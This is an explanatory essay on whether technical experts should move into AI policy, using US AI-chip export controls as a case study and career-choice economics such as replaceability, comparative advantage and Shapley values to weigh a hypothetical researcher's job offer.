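# Should people without policy expertise work on AI policy, and how much would they add?

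## What AI policy work involves and who does it

AI policy work is meant to shape the rules that governments or companies apply to artificial intelligence (AI). It includes research, drafting, advising, advocacy and enforcement. Suppose a machine-learning researcher with no background in law or government is offered a policy job at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing body, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Some colleagues urge her to leave research for the job because few people in government understand the technology. Others tell her that policy is a trade she hasn't learned and should leave to those who have.

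The researcher is an *outside expert*, someone whose training and reputation come from a field other than policy, such as machine learning, security, biology or economics. A *policy specialist* is someone whose training and career are in government, law-making, regulation or advocacy. Most of the public argument about whether outside experts should move into policy comes from people worried about severe risks from AI. Much of it concerns the United States, so some of the advice, such as warnings about party loyalty and life in Washington, is of little use to someone considering a job in London or Brussels.

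### What people in the field do all week

Policy researchers mostly read, talk and write. Many work at think tanks, which try to influence government from outside. One of them might spend a week reading a draft regulation, calling the people it would affect, writing a memo on its weak points and briefing a lawmaker's aide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a typical example of their work, explains two shifts in American chip policy from January 2026 and what might follow from them.

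Technical governance is technical work that makes AI rules workable, such as testing models, tracking chips or writing standards. An evaluator at an outside auditor might spend most of the week building a test for a dangerous capability and running it on an unreleased model, then a day or two writing up what the result does and doesn't establish. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, recommends this path to anyone with a quantitative background. But its *Technical governance* warns that some of these jobs are less technical than they sound and involve more writing and talking about technical subjects than building things.

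Legislative staff work for a single lawmaker or for a committee. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a lawmaker's personal staff handle whatever reaches the office, including constituents' problems, scheduling and press, and also cover several policy areas, which may include AI. Committee staff specialise and do more of the bill drafting. In a week, a committee aide might meet companies and campaigners, argue over the wording of a clause, and prepare questions for a hearing. Nearly all of these jobs are partisan.

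Agency staff turn statutes into detailed rules and apply them. In the US, political appointees set an agency's direction and leave with the president who chose them, while civil servants stay and carry out the rules. A civil servant in an agency that licenses exports might read applications, answer companies' questions about what a definition covers, and redraft the definition if it keeps leading to wrong answers.

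*Advocacy* means direct efforts to persuade decision-makers or the public to adopt a policy. Advocates spend their time visiting lawmakers' offices, calling allies and reporters, and working on the text of amendments. Some, such as the Civic AI Security Program, also give live demonstrations of what AI systems can do.

Company policy staff write a developer's internal rules and handle its compliance with external ones. In the days before a release, they may review test results, argue with a product team about safeguards, and decide what to tell a regulator. These choices affect which models reach the public and how much officials know about them.

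These jobs overlap. The CAISI post is technical governance inside an agency, and the researcher would do well to ask how much of the week goes on testing models and how much on meetings. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of what organisations have published about their hiring, lists eight kinds of skill that governance work needs. Technical or subject knowledge defines only two of them. The others include knowing how institutions work, building relationships across party lines and judging political timing, though few jobs need all of them.

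### One rule, from idea to enforcement

The US controls on exports of AI chips drew on nearly all of these jobs. Officials first made a political judgement that China was using advanced computing to modernise its military, design weapons and watch its citizens, and that denying it the best chips was worth the lost trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, then needed legal authority to act. A 2018 statute gave it that authority and let it skip the usual round of public comment beforehand. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send certain chips to China, with most applications expected to be refused.

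Deciding which chips the rule should cover required engineers. The rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the number of operations the chip could perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip performing 600 trillion eight-bit operations a second scored exactly 4,800. The transfer rate matters because developers train large models on many chips at once, and the chips must constantly pass results to one another.

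Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue (Fortune, 2023). Within weeks it had a chip for Chinese customers that fell outside the rule. The new A800 was based on the A100 but moved data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600 (Reuters, via Disruptive.Asia). The rule covered only chips that met both of its conditions, so a chip that failed to meet one was exempt. Nvidia broke no law, and its spokesperson said the A800 met the government's "clear test". The bureau later acknowledged that chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

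80,000 Hours uses this story to argue for putting more technical people into policy. The story supports that only in part, because the trouble may have come from haste as much as ignorance. The bureau did consult its technical advisory committees before October 2022, and it says it didn't do more because national security required speed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security took a year to fix the 2022 rule. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) answered 43 public comments on 78 topics, and the comments show how entangled the technical and legal work had become. One commenter complained that only a small group with expertise in both export law and semiconductors could follow the 2022 rule. The bureau disagreed but simplified the text anyway. Another pointed out that the processing score depended on counting "operations", a word the rule had not defined and the industry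 used inconsistently. The bureau agreed and rewrote the calculation with one of its advisory committees.

The revised rule dropped the transfer rate as a criterion. It restricted any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more, and any with a score of 1,600 or more and a high "performance density", which is roughly processing power per unit of chip area. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a few large ones. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the revised rule would cover the A800 and its successor, the H800. Dropping the transfer rate would have been enough to cover the A800, because Nvidia had given it the same processing power as the A100.

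Other parts of the 2023 revision were lawyers' work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* describes an exemption for consumer products and a licence requirement that extended to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Someone had to decide what makes a company Chinese, which can't be determined by measuring chips.

In an analysis on the website of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Feith recounts that the Trump administration blocked a China-specific Nvidia chip called the H20 in April 2025, allowed it in July, and approved the more powerful H200 in December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the December decision into effect. It made chips sold in the US eligible for case-by-case review if they scored below 21,000, more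 than four times the 2022 threshold, and stayed under a limit on memory bandwidth. Engineers could explain what a chip scoring 21,000 can do, but it was up to the president to decide whether China should have it. The administration also wanted payment in return for its permission, which raised a question for lawyers. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examined whether the law allowed that.

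Enforcement also requires a mix of all these skills. The January 2026 rule requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment and confirm that the chips match the exporter's description. Catching smugglers takes investigators. In February, the official in charge of export enforcement told a House committee that the government was stepping up its efforts to catch them and that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

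Besides smuggling chips, a Chinese company could get around the controls by renting time on restricted chips in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public about cloud providers in October 2023, and the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close the gap in January 2026, but the bureau did not issue a rule until November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also adds licence requirements for five countries where officials see a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that exporters and data centres must now look into who owns their customers, and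 that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get licences.

Officials had known about remote access for three years, so ignorance of the technology can't explain the wait. The timing looks political, because the rule came a week after Nvidia's chief executive resigned, which heightened concern about rented chips, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's Regulatory Policy team usually writes its regulations, according to a law firm's note, ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022). But the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An engineer who had joined the bureau to improve its rules might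 have had no part in writing this one.

### Several kinds of outside expert

The chip rules called for several kinds of technical expertise. A hardware engineer knows what a processing score measures and how a manufacturer could redesign a chip to keep its score under a limit. A machine-learning researcher knows what the chips are used for. Feith notes that the H20's memory bandwidth made it useful for running AI models at large scale, which a processing score alone would not show. The 2026 rule limits memory bandwidth too. A security specialist can judge whether a data centre's operator can tell who is really renting its machines.

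Economists ask how the controls affect companies on both sides. The Asia Society argues that the restrictions have sped up Chinese investment in domestic chips and may be reducing American firms' revenue and research budgets. If so, the controls could be bad policy even with a perfectly drawn threshold.

Biologists can add little about chips but a great deal about whether a model's answers would help someone make a pathogen, and therefore about which tests a developer should have to run before release. Philosophers can help more with choosing aims than with measurement. For example, legislators take a position, whether or not they notice, on how much certain loss it is reasonable to accept for a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, whose interests count, and whether people not yet born have any.

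So an outside expert in one of these areas may be a beginner in another. The researcher with the CAISI offer can design a test for a language model, but she may be no better than a well-briefed lawyer at defining chip area for a regulation.

### Does the field need people, and does it need this one?

Whether AI policy needs more people is a separate question from whether a particular researcher should work on it, though people often confuse the two when arguing about careers. The field might badly need experienced political operators, which she is not, or her research might be worth more than anything she would do in government. Even a field with plenty of people can still lack her particular expertise.

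Funders and recruiters often only need to answer the first question. She also has to answer the second, which requires more precise terms, mostly from economics. Her *marginal contribution* is the difference that one additional person makes, given everyone already doing the work. If CAISI already employs good evaluators, one more may add much less than the average evaluator achieves. To judge her marginal contribution, she needs a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if she had chosen otherwise.

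The counterfactual depends partly on the candidate who came second. *Replaceability* is how much of a person's work the next-best candidate would have done in the same job. If the runner-up would have run nearly the same tests nearly as well, the researcher is highly replaceable, however important the tests are. But the runner-up takes another job, perhaps pushing out someone else, who moves in turn. This series of moves is a *displacement chain*, and some of the good the researcher does by accepting the job may occur two or three jobs away.

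Her *opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative she gives up, which here is the research she would otherwise have done. It is easy to overlook because nobody sees the papers she would have written.

Economists also distinguish two senses of being good at a task. A person has an *absolute advantage* if she is more productive at it than another person. She has a *comparative advantage* if the other work she gives up to do it is less valuable than what the other person would give up. One person can have the absolute advantage while the other has the comparative advantage. Suppose the researcher is better than a policy analyst at both building tests and writing briefings. If an hour spent on a briefing would keep her from building a test that nobody else could build, but would keep the analyst only from writing a routine memo, the analyst should write the briefing.

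*Personal fit* is how well a particular person is likely to do a particular kind of work. It depends on whether the work suits them as well as on their ability. 80,000 Hours asks readers to be honest about whether they would thrive in Washington, where networking and status count alongside merit and officials often settle things in informal conversation. A researcher with every skill the job requires may still find after six months that she hates it.

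## How to estimate what one more person adds

The researcher with the CAISI offer can combine these terms into a rough calculation. She starts with the value of the work she would do in the new post and subtracts what the next-best candidate would have done there. She then subtracts the loss to her old post, which is the value of her own work there minus the value of her successor's. Finally she adds the effects of the displacement chains that her move sets off, one from each post. Her marginal contribution is therefore:

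*new work − next-best candidate's work − (old work − successor's work) + chain effects*

In an example with invented numbers, researcher A produces 10 units of good a year in research or 6 in policy, and policy specialist B produces 1 in research or 5 in policy. If there is one post of each kind, putting A in research and B in policy yields 15 units a year, and the reverse yields 7. A is better than B at both jobs, but swapping them would gain one unit of policy work and lose nine of research.

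That comparison assumes only B could take over A's research. If another researcher, C, would fill A's old post and produce 9 units, and would otherwise have done nothing useful for the field, then A's departure reduces research output by only one unit. Whether she should go depends on what would have happened to the policy post without her, and on what B does next.

| Policy post without A | What B does if A takes it | Calculation | Change per year |
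|---|---|---|---|
| Stays empty | Nothing changes for B | 6 − 0 − (10 − 9) | +5 |
| B fills it | Leaves the field | 6 − 5 − (10 − 9) | 0 |
| B fills it | Takes another policy post that would have stayed empty | 6 − 5 − (10 − 9) + 5 | +5 |

If the policy post would have stayed empty, A should move as long as her successor in research produces more than 4 units. If B would have filled it and now leaves the field, the successor would have to produce more than 9. The threshold therefore depends on what B does, and A may never have met B. The value of the move also depends on what C gives up. If C leaves other work worth 4 units and nobody picks it up, every figure in the last column drops by 4, which makes the move barely worthwhile in two cases and harmful in the other.

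A won't know which row of the table applies to her, so she has to weight the rows by probability. If she sees a 30% chance that the post would otherwise stay empty, and a 50% chance that B would find another empty post if displaced, the move is worth 3.25 units a year on average. Empty posts also seldom stay empty forever. If the post would have been vacant for three months before B took it, and B leaves the field when A gets it, the move gains 1.25 units in the first year and nothing after that.

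The 10 and the 6 are the hardest numbers to estimate because they compare a better way of testing models with a better-drafted rule, and nobody has a scale that measures both. 80,000 Hours' 2018 article *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* suggests asking an employer what yearly donation it would accept in place of the candidate. This produces a figure in money, but the figure reflects the employer's own goals, so a laboratory and a think tank might give very different answers.

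### Would someone else have done the job?

The best-known argument that a good candidate may add little comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines Sophie, who saves ten lives a week working for a charity. If she turned the job down, a slightly less efficient worker might save nine, so by taking it she saves one additional life a week. MacAskill used this to argue that many graduates would do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary, which he and others came to call "earning to give". Someone else would do the charity work, but hardly anyone else in the well-paid job would donate as much.

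The figure of nine lives out of ten was only an example. MacAskill estimated that half of a typical charity worker's benefit would happen anyway, and he conceded in a footnote that real cases of replacement could be much more complex. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already criticised what he called the "Simple Analysis", which compares a person only with their immediate replacement. He argued that a proper analysis has to follow the whole displacement chain.

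The simple version spread anyway, partly through 80,000 Hours, which Benjamin Todd co-founded. In 2015 Todd qualified it in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He still thought that a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations saves fewer than 100 additional lives, because another surgeon would have done some of the operations. But the argument doesn't show how many fewer. The employer might find nobody else at the same salary. The top candidate might be much better than the runner-up, and the runner-up would be free to do good somewhere else. Todd apologised for the "misleadingly simple view" that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented, and worried that it had put people off valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

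Five years later, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) went through the factors one by one in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*. (Most of the writing on replaceability comes from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good.) Todd thought a top candidate could plausibly have twice the impact of the next one, in which case replaceability would at worst halve the top candidate's contribution. He considered this a small correction compared with the other uncertainties in choosing a career, such as how much good the organisation does, and advised people to focus on those.

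That advice suits a graduate choosing between careers whose value might differ tenfold, but it suits A less well because her two options are close in value. Suppose her successor in research would produce only 5 units, so research loses 5 units if she leaves. The move is justified if nobody else would have done the policy job, since she then adds 6 units there, but not if replaceability halves that to 3.

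80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) explains that the likely gap between a successful candidate and the runner-up depends on how ability varies among applicants. If ability follows a bell curve, the best two tend to get closer as the pool grows. If a few people are many times better than the rest, as may be true of research, the gap between the best two can grow with the pool. A highly competitive post may then have no good substitute for the person hired, although many people assume that a large pool must contain one.

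Todd thought hiring in his own circle looked more like the second pattern. He cited Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. More than a hundred people with very strong résumés applied for a round of research jobs there. It tried out twelve of them and hired five, though it clearly had the money for more. But Todd admitted he didn't know why it stopped at five, and training new staff takes up managers' time, so the case is only weak evidence about the applicants.

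The number of posts can also change. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses the textbook model of supply and demand to estimate how many extra jobs come into being when one more person enters a line of work. One more willing worker lowers pay very slightly. Employers then hire a little more, and some other workers go elsewhere. The expected number of extra jobs is:

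*demand elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)*

Elasticity means how strongly employers' hiring, or people's willingness to do the work, responds to pay. If the two elasticities are equal, one more entrant creates half a job on average. If workers respond three times as strongly as employers, one more entrant creates a quarter of a job. The figure is probably below a half in banking and consultancy, where people can easily switch to other industries, and above a half in charities, whose staff badly want to be there. It is about zero where the number of places is fixed, as it roughly is for trainee barristers in Britain. These are educated guesses, because economists have measured elasticities in very few occupations.

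Some employers don't fit the model well. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* describes "threshold hiring", in which a firm, such as the trading firm Jane Street, hires everyone who clears a certain bar. A person who joins such a firm takes nobody's place, so the number of jobs rises by one. A reader replied that as more good people enter a sector, firms can raise the bar, and someone who would have got in next year doesn't. Threshold hiring therefore still displaces people, but later and less visibly.

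AI policy has both kinds of employer. A government team with a fixed headcount is like the barristers, while a well-funded non-profit that can't find enough people able to test models is like Jane Street. Government jobs are harder to classify because their pay doesn't fall when one more engineer applies. If plenty of qualified people want the job at the official salary, A's application creates no new post. But if the salary is so far below what companies offer that nobody else qualified will take it, A fills a post that would otherwise stay empty.

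According to *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, written by a civil servant, a machine-learning expert willing to work in government will probably fill a job that could have gone unfilled, or free another applicant to take one. This is an impression from inside one government, and no figures support it. After working through the whole subject, the writer admitted to having no idea how to compare two policy jobs then under consideration.

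A's 6 units should also be a marginal figure. If she is joining a team that already has twenty evaluators, she should base it on the tests they haven't had time to run. Todd pointed out that in a small new organisation, an extra person may add more than the previous hire did, because everyone can then specialise.

### What the displaced people do next

In the third row of the table, B moved straight into an empty post, but chains are often longer. Suppose B takes a job from D, who would have produced 4 units in it, and D moves to a post that would have stayed empty and produces 3 units there. A's move still adds nothing. B produces one unit more in D's old job than D would have, and D adds 3 in the new one, so the chain adds 4 units. If D leaves the field instead, the chain adds 1 unit.

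Nobody can trace a real chain that far. But if the number of posts is fixed and they are all about equally important, A need only compare herself with the person who ends up outside AI policy, because everyone else in the chain just moves to another post. In the example that person is D, and A's 6 units minus D's 4, minus the one unit lost in research, again gives 1. Baseball statisticians rate players in much the same way, against a substitute any team could easily sign. A researcher may find it easier to picture someone who would only just get a job in AI policy than to guess who came second for a particular post.

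Todd noticed that being replaceable and freeing people up tend to balance out. If someone as good as A was ready to take the job, A's arrival frees that person for other work, and if nobody was, A isn't replaceable. Arden Koehler, who was interviewing him, raised a case where the two don't balance. If only a hundred really valuable posts exist and A takes the hundredth, the runner-up has no other really valuable post to take. Todd agreed that this would make A more replaceable, and that a shortage of managers and organisations able to take people on makes this situation more likely. The runner-up could still earn to give, but that might achieve much less than the job would have.

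The example so far assumes that everyone in the chain wants the same things. Suppose instead that A mainly wants to prevent catastrophic misuse of AI, while B mainly wants to protect artists' copyright. If B's next post is worth 5 units by B's standards but only 1 by A's, the last row of the table gives A a gain of 1, because most of what she made possible serves B's aims. The discount for differing aims probably grows along the chain. The runner-up for a job on catastrophic risk may well share A's concerns, but the person the runner-up displaces from a general technology post is less likely to.

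In policy, the runner-up may oppose A's goals. If B would have used the post to weaken a testing rule that A supports, A might count B's work there as −3. Subtracting −3 raises the value of her move to 6 + 3 − 1, or 8 units. But if B finds another post with just as much influence over the rule, B does the same 3 units of harm there, and the gain falls to 5. The civil servant avoided this problem by leaving out party politics and writing only about colleagues who agree on what counts as good. Someone considering work for a legislator can't leave party politics out, and should ask what the other candidates would try to do with the job as well as how good at it they are.

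### Who should move when people can coordinate

A produces most in research and B in policy, so they would reach the best arrangement, 15 units, if each took their own best job. They don't need the theory of comparative advantage to find it. The theory matters when two people would produce most in the same job but only one can take it.

In the 2018 article, 80,000 Hours illustrates this with Carlie and Dave. Carlie would produce 2 units in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave 1 or 4. If outreach has room for both, both should do it, for a total of 11. If each kind of work needs only one person, the best arrangement is Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, which yields 8 units, while swapping them would yield 6. Dave should take the research job even though he would produce more in outreach and Carlie would be better at research, because he gives up only 3 units by moving to research and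 she would give up 5.

All this depends on whether Dave is willing to change roles. If he will do outreach whatever Carlie does, a second person in outreach adds nothing, and she should do research after all. The article concludes that comparative advantage matters most in a group whose members respond to one another's choices and whose skills are a poor match for its needs. For comparative advantage to matter, it must also be true that each extra person in a role adds less than the last, or that different roles depend on each other. Otherwise people should do whatever achieves the most at the margin.

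AI policy only partly meets these conditions. The roles depend on each other, since a good test is of little use if no rule requires it, and this is why people argue about the ratio of researchers to advocates. A few dozen people who know each other and work on the same risks can realistically coordinate. But the other applicants for a job at the Commerce Department may be lawyers and engineers who have never heard of A and won't change their plans to suit hers. In this wider labour market, A does better to estimate what other people will choose and treat those choices as given. 80,000 Hours recommends roughly this, telling readers to start with the job in which they would do the most good on their own and to adjust only as far as they have evidence about other people.

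Denise Melchin, writing about careers in effective altruism, warned that people compare themselves with their friends, who tend to resemble them, or with whoever looks most impressive on Facebook. Someone very good at starting projects may think the skill is ordinary because all her friends start projects too. Melchin thought people should usually compare themselves with everyone in the movement. Where outsiders would fill the same jobs, the comparison should include them too. For example, the United Nations can already hire plenty of capable development economists, whether or not they have heard of effective altruism.

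A could make this mistake in both directions. Everyone in a machine-learning laboratory can tell a sound evaluation from a bad one, so she may not realise how rare that ability is among applicants for policy jobs. She may also be the clearest writer in the laboratory and think this qualifies her to brief legislators, but she would be competing with people who have written briefings every week for ten years. For both skills, theQuestion is how she compares with the others who might get the job. That group changes over time, and 80,000 Hours advises readers to consider whether a shortage will last, since a skill that is scarce today may be common by the time someone has spent three years learning it.

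Ben West wrote *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at* while hiring for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit. Some people had told him they should stay in their jobs because they were the best in the world at tuning their company's obscure database and no charity needed that done. West replied that they were considering the supply of labour but ignoring the demand for it. A middling graphic designer at the right organisation may do more good than the world's best database engineer at the wrong one. Applicants rarely know who else has applied or how badly the employer needs someone, so West advised them to apply and tell the employer they would be happy to lose to a better candidate. He thought comparative advantage was useful when two friends are the only candidates for the same two jobs, but that this seldom happens and the theory misleads people more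 often than it helps.

Todd, Melchin and West address different mistakes but agree on much. None of them thinks that being the best at something is enough reason to do it, or that having many other applicants is enough reason to stay away. All three think the answer depends on facts about other people that a candidate can't discover by thinking about her own talents. Todd advises asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, and West's advice is similar.

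West's advice is not enough in A's case, because a hiring manager knows the applicants for one post but not whether A's successor in research would produce 9 units or 3, and has reason to want the best candidate either way. A has to estimate the loss to research herself, by asking her current colleagues who would take over her work and what they would have to drop. She needs to ask the manager how far ahead of the runner-up she is, how long the post would stay vacant without her, and where the other finalists are likely to go. 80,000 Hours suggests similar questions. Managers may not answer all of them, but she would learn a lot even from "we'd have to advertise again". She can only find out how well she would do in policy work, which she has never tried, by doing some of it.

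### Sharing the credit

People's marginal contributions can add up to more than they achieved together. Suppose A designs a test for dangerous models and B persuades a legislature to require it. Together they achieve 16 units. Alone, A would have achieved 4, because some developers would have adopted her test voluntarily, and B would have achieved 2 by getting a vaguer requirement into law. The result would therefore have been 14 units lower without A and 12 lower without B. Both figures are correct, but they sum to 26 because each includes the 10 units that required both people. If a funder added up the contributions claimed by every group behind a successful bill, the total could easily be several times the bill's value.

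The sum of people's counterfactual contributions can also be too low. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual contribution of zero, even though mathematics gained from their work.

Sempere recommends a measure from game theory, the Shapley value, which avoids both problems. A person's Shapley value is the average of what they add across all the orders in which the group's members could have joined. If A joins first, she adds 4 units and B then adds 12. If B joins first, B adds 2 and A then adds 14. A's Shapley value is the average of 4 and 14, which is 9, and B's is the average of 12 and 2, which is 7. The two values sum to the total of 16, as Shapley values always do. People who contribute equally also receive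 equal values, so Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus.

Sempere also considers three equally qualified people, all otherwise idle, who apply for a job that produces 100 units of value. None of them makes a counterfactual difference. The Shapley value gives each applicant 8.33 units and the employer the other 75. If there were only one applicant, that person and the employer would get 50 units each. When good candidates are plentiful, most of the credit goes to whoever created the job. This matters for an outside expert who could start a team instead of joining one.

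Sempere goes further and proposes that people should choose what to do by their Shapley values. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. The two small projects would produce 20 units in total, but if both donors fund the big one, each can truthfully claim to have made a difference of 15, which looks better than 10. The Shapley value of the big project is only 7.5 for each donor, so donors who maximised their Shapley values would choose the small projects.

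The objection is that sharing credit this way can go badly wrong once other people have made their choices. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the big project and can't get it back. Alice's money will now produce 15 units if she completes the big project and 10 if she funds the small one. If she still credits herself with half of the big project, she will compare 7.5 with 10, fund the small one and leave the world 5 units worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued along these lines against judging an act by one's share of what a group achieves.

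Defenders of the Shapley value answer that Alice has applied it wrongly. Bob has already paid, so they say she should average only over choices still to be made. That gives the right result, but Alice is then the only person still choosing, and Sempere notes that for a single agent the Shapley value equals the ordinary counterfactual.

Counterfactual reasoning also wasn't really to blame for the original mistake. If Alice expects Bob to fund a small project, giving half the money for the big one would achieve nothing, so she should fund a small one too. Alice and Bob needed to talk to each other. *Counterfactual credit assignment* describes a game in which two players score 4 if both press a green button, 3 if both press a red one and 2 if they differ. If Alice is about to press red, Bob can persuade her to press green and then press green himself. The score rises from 3 to 4, and Bob gets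 credit for speaking up under ordinary counterfactual reasoning. The Shapley value's defenders have a stronger argument when they say that few choices are completely settled. A foundation that sees another funder step in this year may give less next year, and a donor who treats the foundation's money as fixed will miss that.

The Shapley value can mislead someone with a job offer by crediting her with work that would have happened anyway. Suppose one of Sempere's three applicants could instead run a project worth 5 units that nobody else would take on. The other two applicants are just as good and have nothing else to do, so the post produces 100 units whether or not she takes it. If she does, the project never happens and 5 units are lost, even though she gets 8.33 units of credit for the job. The Shapley value is a reasonable way for a funder to divide the credit for a bill that has passed,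 but A should decide about CAISI by asking what would happen if she said no.

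## The case for moving technical people into policy

Many of the people urging the researcher to take the CAISI job believe that if she said no, nobody else who could do it well would take it. They argue that AI rules often fail on technical details, and that few people in policy can get those details right. They add that even a modest technical background would be a great improvement in many posts, so those posts don't require a brilliant scientist.

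The fullest version of the argument is *Techies Wanted*, an essay that a contractor for Open Philanthropy wrote between mid-2024 and early 2025. It is written for technical people who have ruled out policy because they don't see themselves as political. 80,000 Hours makes much the same case in its 2026 career review of technical governance, which describes people with quantitative backgrounds as "badly undersupplied" in policy work.

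The contractor's first complaint is that AI proposals often put off the hardest part. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden told agencies to write guidelines for safe AI and benchmarks for auditing dangerous capabilities, but more than a year later the contractor thought it was still unclear what the guidelines should contain. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have relied on legal liability and left companies to work out their own safety policies. The contractor didn't blame the drafters, since a president can reasonably leave details to agencies, but someone still has to settle those details.

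Some rules also depend on tools that nobody has built. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared AI rules in the European Union, the United States and China with what researchers could do. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they use more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model, but in 2024 officials had no way to verify whether anyone was training a large model. Chinese rules require companies to keep their recommendation algorithms "oriented towards mainstream values", though no training method could guarantee this.

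Reuel and colleagues also give an example from aviation. Engineers at the US aviation regulator didn't fully understand a piece of flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. They classed it as low-risk, so it escaped closer scrutiny, and investigators later implicated it in two crashes. This example supports only part of the argument, because a lack of resources and pressure from industry also contributed to the failure, and the regulator already employed engineers. An agency can hire people with technical degrees and still have nobody who understands the particular system it has to judge.

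### Where technical knowledge changes the result

If a legislature bans the release of any model with "dangerous biological capabilities", someone has to turn that phrase into tasks that a model can pass or fail, choose the pass mark, and decide how hard testers should try to draw the ability out. A model may fail only because the testers prompted it badly, or pass because the questions were in its training data. If nobody in government can make these choices, developers will make them. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who runs the non-profit Transluce, warns in *Building technology to drive AI governance* that without reproducible tests, developers largely decide how to measure their own systems. Good tests also take a lot of work. METR, a non-profit that tests models, often spends person-months on one set of tests, partly because people have to attempt the same tasks for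 comparison.

Testing is one of many technical problems in AI governance. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) set out a research agenda covering data, computing power, models and their use after release. For each, they ask how outsiders could assess it, get access to it, verify claims about it and keep it secure. They also match problems to people's backgrounds, suggesting that hardware engineers could work on verifying where a chip is, cryptographers on verifying what data a model learned from, and statisticians on forecasting. Many of the tools they describe are speculative, and they don't claim that all of them can work. They also warn that governments could misuse some of them, for example by monitoring chips to spy on legitimate users.

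Researchers have made progress on some of these problems since 2024. One question in the agenda was whether an outsider could tell if a chip was training a model, running a finished one (inference) or doing something else, which an inspector enforcing a limit on training would need to know. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current in five-second stretches. The chip trained and ran 17 language models and did 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier told the three categories apart with 97% accuracy, even on models it hadn't seen. Training stands out because the chip's power use dips regularly, when it stops to update the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned.

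Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three, and it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth disguise hides small updates among long stretches of inference. The classifier caught it only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, but adding a rule that looks for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. The work is progress, but it covers one chip, while leading developers train on many thousands. An inspector would also need physical access to the hardware, and developers may come up with better disguises.

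Methods for locating chips are closer to use. The simplest sends a chip a signal from a known place and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this method as feasible in the near term, but says tamper-resistant location hardware and on-chip meters for computation still need research. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, reports that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips.

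The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to use location checks, inspections or a similar safeguard against smuggling. One of its sponsors, Bill Foster, was a particle physicist who designed computer chips before he entered politics. Foster said the technology to track chips was readily available, and the independent experts interviewed for Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* agreed. In March 2026, an industry association that includes Nvidia called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

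A legislator who has designed chips is probably harder to deter with claims that a proposal is infeasible. But the reporters got the same answer by asking independent experts, and an aide with no science degree could have done that too. Knowing the answer didn't get the bill passed quickly either. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and Congress was still considering it in November 2026.

Some flaws in the bill could be spotted without engineering knowledge. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) admits to having no legal experience but noticed that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which needn't be random. A smuggler who knew when the inspectors were coming could return the chips beforehand or remove incriminating records.

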